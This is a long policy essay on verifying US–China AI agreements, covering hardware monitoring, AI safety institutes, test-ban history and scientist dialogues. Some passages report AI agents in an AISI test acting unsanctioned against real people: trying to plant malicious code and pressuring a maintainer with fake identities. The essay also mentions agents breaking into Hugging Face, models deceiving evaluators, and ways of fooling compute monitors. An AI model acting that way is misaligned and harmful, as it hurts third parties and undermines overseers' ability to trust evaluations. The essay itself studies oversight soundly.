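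The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson added training data to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, and once it made up about 5 per cent of them, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless. The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor.

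Two other teams also tested software that had learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that their software distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but that detection of the best-disguised training fell to 48 per cent in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. The first team then added a test that restored detection to at least 98 per cent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a whole data centre, but uses simulated readings.

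None of these experiments would help much in verifying a limit on the pace of automated research. They distinguish training from inference, but an AI agent doing research runs on inference, just as a chatbot does. To tell the agent from the chatbot, inspectors would have to see what the model was working on.

### Testing models on secure hardware

A limit on dangerous capabilities requires evaluations that both governments trust. Verification researchers propose running them on a small group of chips that both sides have examined and can guard together. The developer would load its model in encrypted form, the chips would compute its hash and run the agreed tests, and inspectors would receive only the hash and the results. Inspectors could then check that the model in use has the same hash as the tested model.

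Some of the technology already exists. Many chips can run encrypted work that their owner cannot read, but Baker and colleagues list the jointly secured cluster itself among the things that still need to be built.

Even with perfect hardware, the tests might give the wrong answer. A matching hash proves that the released model is the one that was tested, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently after release. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that China's latest AI safety framework names models that deceive evaluators as a risk.

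Inexpensive further training can also remove a model's safeguards and change its hash. Inspectors would therefore need to try such training themselves, and to repeat their tests after every substantial change to a model that passed. This could be a serious burden for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

### How the evidence compares with seismic records

The best evidence a country can gather about another country's AI without its permission is the size and location of its large data centres. This is roughly like being able to detect an explosion but not identify it.

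Software also changes much faster than rock. Once seismologists had worked out how the rock under Semipalatinsk carries waves, they could apply the result to later tests there. Kimpson recorded about four minutes of ordinary inference on one day and used the recording as a standard for other days. This standard wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on the same chip. Recordings spread over several days were much more reliable, but an operator that serves many models would have to record each kind of work and update the recordings whenever its software changed.

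A compute limit, unlike a yield limit, would weaken over time. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy whatever the bomb's design, but a fixed number of operations produces a better model each year as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25×10^25 in three years, and a developer could train it in 100 days on about 3,600 of the same chips instead of 29,000. Governments could lower the limit, but they would have to look for much smaller projects. By Shavit's estimates, finding runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million H100s takes about 13 times as many inspections as finding runs of 1.3×10^26.

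Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to verifying AI than it was to detecting nuclear tests. A seismic record revealed an explosion's place, time and approximate size, but almost nothing about how to build the bomb. The evidence that best explains an AI model is its weights, data and code, which are what a rival would want to steal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show each side that the other is following the rules while letting both keep their most important secrets. Hashes and sealed test facilities are attempts to do this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

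AI verification has some advantages over nuclear verification. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, while uranium is a common mineral. Today's largest models also need tens of thousands of these chips, in facilities that draw as much power as a town. Experiments are much cheaper too. Measuring decoupling took a nuclear explosion, but Kimpson ran 62 separate tests on one chip and published the recordings for anyone to reanalyse. If governments paid for the work, researchers might need less than the thirty years that seismologists took.

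### What Chinese and American experts could accept now

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses how the two countries might cooperate on verification through outside oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. It concludes that practical arrangements will need more research, more testing, and talks with governments and industry. The paper shows agreement on which methods deserve study, but not yet on how well any of them works.

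Inspection of registered chips comes closest to something both sides could accept. The mathematics is simple, arms inspectors have long experience of similar visits, and a Chinese expert can check the sampling formula as easily as an American one. The obstacle is access, because American companies would have to show foreign inspectors their most valuable data centres, and China would have to open plants and military sites where it might keep chips. Moving sampled chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggested, would ease the concern about data centres but not the one about plants and military sites.

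Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to start, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers and interviewees would also face unequal risks. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about secret training could face far worse than the dismissal an American colleague might fear.

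Power meters and network taps need several more years of work, even by an optimistic estimate. Kimpson has good measurements from one chip, much as the Geneva experts had good measurements from one underground explosion. A treaty would need error rates for thousands of chips running many kinds of software, measured while the operator is trying to cheat. Experts in both countries would be more likely to trust these error rates if they had measured them together on the same equipment.

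Evaluations on secure hardware are furthest from acceptance, because the two sides would have to agree on both the machine and what its test results mean. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up verification research so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they support the research because it would give governments the choice.

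## Whether AI safety institutes could do what weapons laboratories did

Before a treaty can rely on chip inspections, power meters or sealed test facilities, someone has to build the equipment, try to cheat it, and tell each government how much to trust its readings. For nuclear testing, weapons laboratories, which are state-owned and design nuclear weapons, did much of this work. For AI, people usually propose giving the job to AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023, and several other governments have followed.

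### What the laboratories gave to arms control

Weapons laboratories supplied knowledge of nuclear weapons. Bomb designers could say how much they would learn from a very small test, and therefore how low a limit on test size had to be to restrict weapons development. The laboratories also built measuring instruments and lent staff to negotiating delegations. C. Paul Robinson, who led the American delegation to the nuclear testing talks in Geneva from 1988 to 1990, had earlier run the weapons programme at Los Alamos.

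Their fourth contribution was to assure their own government that its remaining weapons would still work under a limit on testing. A president who accepts such a limit has to convince the Senate of this, and senators would want to hear it from the weapons' designers.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States had still not ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1987, thirteen years after signing it. Earlier administrations had thought distant seismic stations were accurate enough to check its 150-kiloton limit. From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for measurements at the test site using CORRTEX, a method from Los Alamos.

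To use CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable progressively as it spreads through the rock. An instrument on the surface keeps sending pulses down the cable, and each pulse reflects from the point where the cable is crushed. The time a pulse takes to return shows how much cable is left, and so how far the shock wave has travelled. In the simplest case, a very strong shock spreading from a single point, its radius *R* after time *t* is

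*R* = *k*(*Y*/*ρ*)^(1/5) *t*^(2/5)

where *Y* is the yield, *ρ* is the density of the rock and *k* is a constant. The yield therefore depends on the fifth power of the radius, and a 5 per cent error in the radius changes the estimated yield by about 28 per cent. Real rock behaves less simply, so analysts also relied on records of earlier explosions. But the formula shows why inspectors needed to know exactly where the cable lay in relation to the bomb, which meant working beside another country's weapon.

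American officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of about 1.3 for large tests. Seismologists expected to do equally well once they could calibrate a site with explosions of known yield, so on-site measurements could improve the seismic method as well as compete with it. CORRTEX could not find a hidden test, because inspectors had to be told where to put the cable. It suited a government like Reagan's, which would accept a limit on yields but opposed a total ban.

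The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the two sides settled the dispute. In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides agreed to explode one bomb at each country's test site, where both would measure the yield. The foreign ministers signed the plan in Moscow in May 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Distant stations also recorded the explosions, so scientists could compare seismic estimates with the on-site measurements.

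On the day of the second explosion, the administration said it believed the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). No one could have compared the results properly by then. The administration wanted CORRTEX both before and after the experiment, so the demonstration did more to make the method acceptable to the Soviet Union than to change American officials' minds.

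Several participants thought the meetings mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory, recalled that the two sides built trust by working through the job step by step. Participants are likely to remember such a project warmly, but these were bomb designers whose governments had kept them apart for decades.

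In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously, and it entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the rules never applied to a Soviet explosion.

### Laboratory contacts in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that unpaid Russian weapons scientists might sell their skills, or that thieves might steal plutonium from poorly guarded stores. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, whose own directors had just been to the United States. The laboratories then did physics experiments together, and from 1994 they worked together directly on better locks, sensors and accounting for nuclear material.

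*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, applies Haas's and Adler's idea of an epistemic community to these programmes. It finds that the scientists' network helped define what the two governments wanted in the confused period after 1991, and that contacts from before the Cold War ended were among the main reasons for its early success. This fits Haas's view that experts have most influence when leaders are unsure of their interests. The network's influence later declined as Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests deepened the divisions among them. The loss of resources was severe. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself after months in which he could not pay his staff.

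### When the laboratories opposed a ban

The laboratories could also use their authority against arms control, as Teller and Lawrence had done in 1957. In June 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, met President Carter, who was negotiating a total test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. They told him that without tests the country could not be sure its weapons would keep working. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, disagreed. He and two other experienced weapons physicists, J. Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, wrote to Carter that inspecting and rebuilding the weapons would be enough to keep them reliable.

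Carter shortened the ban he was proposing, and the talks ended without a treaty. Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the energy secretary had objected too, so the directors may have overrated their influence. But a president who overruled the directors would have had to defend the treaty in the Senate against objections from the people responsible for the bombs.

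President Clinton had more success in 1995, when the directors accepted a total ban on tests after he promised several billion dollars a year for computers, lasers and other ways to study weapons without exploding them. Their support was still qualified. In 1999 Robinson, by then director of Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, told senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty about the weapons. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty six days later, 51 to 48.

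These directors knew more about the weapons than almost anyone, and their laboratories' main work depended on testing. Officials could not easily tell whether their advice came from their knowledge or from their laboratories' interest in testing. Carter at least had a second opinion from people who knew the weapons equally well and no longer ran a laboratory.

### The British, American and Chinese institutes

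The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the science ministry. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The US government recently renamed this counterpart from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

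| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80–90 million | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Power over companies | None; testing is voluntary | None; testing is voluntary |
| Access to models | Unreleased models, sometimes with the developers' filters switched off | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards |
| Ties to intelligence agencies | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; appointed a former GCHQ official as interim director in 2025 | Works with intelligence agencies on test methods; the NSA has a separate classified role |

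The British budget is an estimate from two comparisons with the American centre. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half the loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Either way, both institutes' budgets are tiny compared with that of Los Alamos, which spends around $5 billion a year.

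The American centre has had good access to models. By May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that experts from other agencies may take part.

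The centre's standing inside the government is much weaker. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think it could gain influence and money.

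The government also reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its evaluations, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) protested in a letter. At least two assessments have appeared since, both of Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists one of GLM-5.2, and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. A body that publishes findings on a rival's products but not on its own country's will have trouble persuading the rival that it is neutral.

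An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order invites companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. The most sensitive measurements may therefore come from an intelligence agency, and scientists outside the government may never see them.

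The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and is designed largely for contact with experts abroad. It has no known power to make a company hand over a model. China's internet regulator has that power and requires companies to assess and register many AI services before offering them to the public.

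CnAISDA does have scientific prestige. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Yi Zeng and the public policy scholar Xue Lan. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that all three have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to highlight such statements, but the scientists made them publicly. Yao warned of "existential risks" shortly after CnAISDA was founded in June 2025.

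### Joint tests and the missing member

The institutes have an international network, founded in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

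Members have tested models together several times. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan in which institutes tested AI agents on tasks involving sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The aim was to find better shared ways of testing agents rather than to decide whether a particular agent was safe, so the exercise was more like calibrating seismometers than checking compliance with a treaty.

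The members then wrote down what they had learned in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance on good practice, completed around a July meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests that suit the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and record results. These details matter because two institutes can get different but correct scores for the same model if they give it different amounts of computing time. The members have not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than the model alone.

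Pairs of institutes have produced more specific findings. Britain and the United States jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release in late 2024. Their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. China could dispute that finding by running its own tests, because Kimi's weights are open. But no Chinese institute helped design the test, whereas Soviet scientists brought their own instruments to Nevada.

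### What the British institute found in 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the agents access to the internet, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations, although no one had asked them to. In the worst case an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

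AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent). These rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering help to others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to this single chain of events, so the figures show that such behaviour can happen but are little help in estimating how often it would.

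AISI also made mistakes. In some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked, and learned of the problem from a general security alert. It then stopped every run within an hour, warned the people affected, and asked METR for an outside review. AISI published an account of its errors within days, which weapons laboratories seldom did when they misjudged dangerous experiments.

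In September AISI studied the same kind of behaviour more safely by testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, entirely in simulation. It found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result is stronger than July's because AISI controlled the conditions and could repeat the runs.

An institute can show that a model behaves in a certain way under stated conditions, and that one model does so more often than another. It is much less able to explain which part of the training produced the behaviour or predict whether the next model will share it. In July, AISI could not say when the agents realised they were affecting real people, and its investigation depended partly on help from Anthropic and OpenAI.

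### Measuring what someone else built

Institutes fall furthest short of weapons laboratories in their knowledge of the technology they assess. Los Alamos designed the bombs whose yields it measured, whereas AISI examines models that companies designed and can change without asking it. Hiring people who have worked at these companies helps to some extent, because they know how frontier models were being built when they left. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American centre, and Geoffrey Irving came to AISI after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

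Institutes do much better at providing instruments. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and tools for reading long records of what an agent did. A Chinese laboratory can download Inspect and run the same test as AISI, much as scientists in many countries could order copies of standard seismic records. But these instruments only measure how models behave. To show that a country is not secretly training a forbidden model, governments would need the chip inspections and meters that verification researchers are still developing.

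Institutes could also provide staff for delegations, although the three bodies would have different instructions. CAISI's mandate includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CnAISDA's scientists are used to meeting foreigners, but may know less about unreleased Chinese models than the engineers who trained them. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives her a standing at home that CAISI's leaders lack, but Britain's agreement matters less than that of the United States or China.

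An institute's measurements can help assure its own government that a limit is tolerable. AISI estimated in July that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber capability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. An American president considering a slowdown would want to know that figure, because it indicates how soon a rival could catch up. But it is hard to get officials to listen. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government barred foreigners from using them in June. Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision, which a handful of senior officials and businessmen fought over.

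More money would only partly solve this. One bill in Congress would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, and another draft would authorise $100 million. Some lawmakers have also considered moving the centre to another department, such as the Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos and Livermore. AI evaluators would then work more closely with people who know how to handle secrets and support arms negotiations, but they would not learn how to build a frontier model there.

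### Company laboratories as the closer match

In some ways the research divisions of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are closer to the weapons laboratories than any institute is. Their staff design the models, see them fail during training and can test changes directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's investigators found its Astra model could discover flaws in well-defended software and combine them into working attacks. Outsiders could test parts of that claim, but OpenAI defined the "critical" level of cyber risk and decided when Astra had reached it.

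Companies, like the laboratories, also have a stake in the outcome. A director who told Carter that tests were essential was defending his laboratory's work as well as the country's weapons, and an executive who tells a president that a limit is unworkable may be defending sales. The conflict of interest is stronger at a company because its staff own shares. But employees of several companies asked for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, while the weapons laboratories never asked for a slowdown in testing.

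Weapons laboratories and AI laboratories differ most in who controls them. The US and Soviet governments owned the laboratories that took part in the 1988 experiment and could send their designers to each other's test sites. American AI companies have agreed to supervise themselves under the September accord with the White House. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027. Embedded evaluators may give outsiders a better view of the models, but the companies still set most of the terms.

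An AI version of the 1988 experiment would therefore need both kinds of organisation. Company engineers would have to explain how a model worked and what they would lose under a limit, while institute staff ran the measurements and checked the engineers' claims. It would be easiest to start with open-weight models, because neither side's companies would have to reveal secrets. For an unreleased model, the American centre would have to ask the developer for permission, and it could not order engineers to attend.

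## US–China dialogues among AI scientists and what came of them

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, so much of the discussion between Chinese and American AI experts has been unofficial. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in 2023. Like the Pugwash conferences, IDAIS is a Track II (unofficial) dialogue. Each meeting produces a short consensus statement that the scientists sign. Official talks have been rarer. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in May 2024, then went more than two years without another.

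### From a general warning to cyberattacks

About twenty people signed the first statement on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They included the four founders, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to IDAIS, they said coordinated action was critical to prevent uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". They asked governments to register the most capable models, track AI incidents and require independent audits. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories hoped to inform the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, which opened the next day, but IDAIS names no official who received their statement.

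Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, joined for the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. About 25 people signed a list of red lines, which said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its creators. The signatories compared their task with that of the Cold War, when they said coordination between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The next day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but does not say who they were or what they did afterwards.

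It is hard to tell whether AI companies have crossed some of these lines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, which looks like the kind of cyberattack the signatories wanted to rule out. Anthropic's systems do about a quarter of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision, and whether that supervision counts as human approval depends on how "approval" is defined. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was clearer, because it was a number and seismologists could try to measure whether a test had exceeded it.

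A red line is also of little use if governments cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, took up this problem. Just over thirty people signed the resulting statement, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. They called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for agreements and institutions to deal with AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on verification. They presented the statement to a group of policymakers, whom IDAIS does not identify.

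The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Just over thirty people signed a statement that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Deception would also make the evaluations that verification depends on less reliable. The signatories wanted mandatory evaluations and monitoring, systems that are safe by design, and red lines, with an international body helping to verify compliance. They met senior Chinese officials and technology executives afterwards.

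The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, turned to how criminals and terrorists might use AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories and does not mention a meeting with officials. The declaration's full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that, on current trends, non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems.

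The London signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. They also asked developers of these models to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data, and asked governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

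The Chinese signatories made a real concession by agreeing to this, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. The forecast is also useful because it has a date, although "certain" state-level capabilities leaves room for argument about whether it came true. London was less ambitious than Shanghai in other ways. Its signatories asked each leading country to build its own capacity to evaluate models, whereas the Shanghai signatories had wanted an international body. Rival governments can agree fairly easily to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, because this puts few limits on the governments themselves.

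### Who signed and who did not

The table counts people whose first listed post was at a technology company. The London meeting is not included.

| Meeting | Signatories | From companies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | About 20 | 0 | None |
| Beijing, 2024 | About 25 | 3 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI |
| Venice, 2024 | Just over 30 | 2 | Zhipu AI, Anthropic |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Just over 30 | 3 | Anthropic, StepFun, RealAI |

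Only five people from companies that develop large general-purpose models signed any of these four statements. Four worked for Chinese companies: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun. The fifth, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, signed twice. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI signed. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, listed himself as an adviser to xAI.

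No serving American official signed the statements. Two of the Shanghai signatories work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, so the Chinese group was somewhat closer to its government. Well-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, such as Yann LeCun and Arvind Narayanan, did not sign. The statements therefore show that worried scientists in China and the West agree with one another, but they are weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

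Many more company researchers signed "Pacing the Frontier", but they addressed that letter to the US government. IDAIS has Chinese participants but few people who build the newest American models, so its members would struggle to answer a technical question about an unreleased system. By contrast, the Soviet and American scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 included people who had worked on their own countries' bombs. But the small number of company signatories makes IDAIS harder to dismiss as an industry project. IDAIS says that the Safe AI Forum, which supports its meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

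### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a smaller dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, before IDAIS began. Fu Ying, then chair of CISS, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led it at first. Most participants have been former officials, retired officers and foreign policy specialists, with some technologists. They publish less than IDAIS does.

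The early rounds dealt with military AI, including which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how closely people should supervise such weapons. The two sides also worked on a common glossary. Shared definitions matter because "human control" could mean that an officer approves each shot or that a general approves a plan and leaves the rest to software. If two governments promise human control without agreeing on which they mean, each may later accuse the other of breaking the promise.

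The subject has since widened to the risks of AI models in general. Tsinghua CISS argues that, because the major powers distrust each other so deeply, one of them could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. It also argues that neither country would benefit if small groups gained biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the governments regularly share information and research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models. It says this should not be a negotiation in which each side gives something up. Red lines and limits on releases could follow once the two sides trust each other more, and talks on export controls should be separate.

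Even this narrower subject involves secrets. A good set of test questions about pathogens could help someone make a pathogen, and a detailed account of how a safeguard failed shows others how to get around it. Test scores can reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Experts can more safely discuss how to design a test, how to make scores comparable, or what counts as an incident. They can also test the same open-weight model separately and compare the results. The separation between safer and more sensitive topics is imperfect, because better tests help a developer improve its models. But American and Russian weapons laboratories managed a similar separation in the 1990s, working together on locks and sensors for nuclear material while keeping their bomb designs secret.

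Other unofficial channels have taken up AI. In October 2025, American and Chinese delegates to a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses systemic risks no country can address alone, according to their consensus text, published by the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting in Beijing that included both Chinese officials and outside experts.

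### Official talks in 2024

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the science ministry and other agencies. Geopolitechs infers that the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, whereas China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship.

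The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on chip exports. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides still called the talks constructive. That August, China's account of a meeting between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The second round did not take place before President Biden left office.

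Biden and Xi Jinping reached one specific understanding when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first such commitment by the two countries' leaders. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to let software start a nuclear war, and it included no means of verification.

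### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments described the results differently.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
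| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said both leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself | Xi said the countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

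China announced the May agreement first, as recorded in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks planned for the autumn would be the first on AI under his administration. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina before the talks were due to start, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

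The September texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The leaders' own positions were further apart, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

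On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Bessent described the military understanding the next day on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing whether to fire on a truck, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack.

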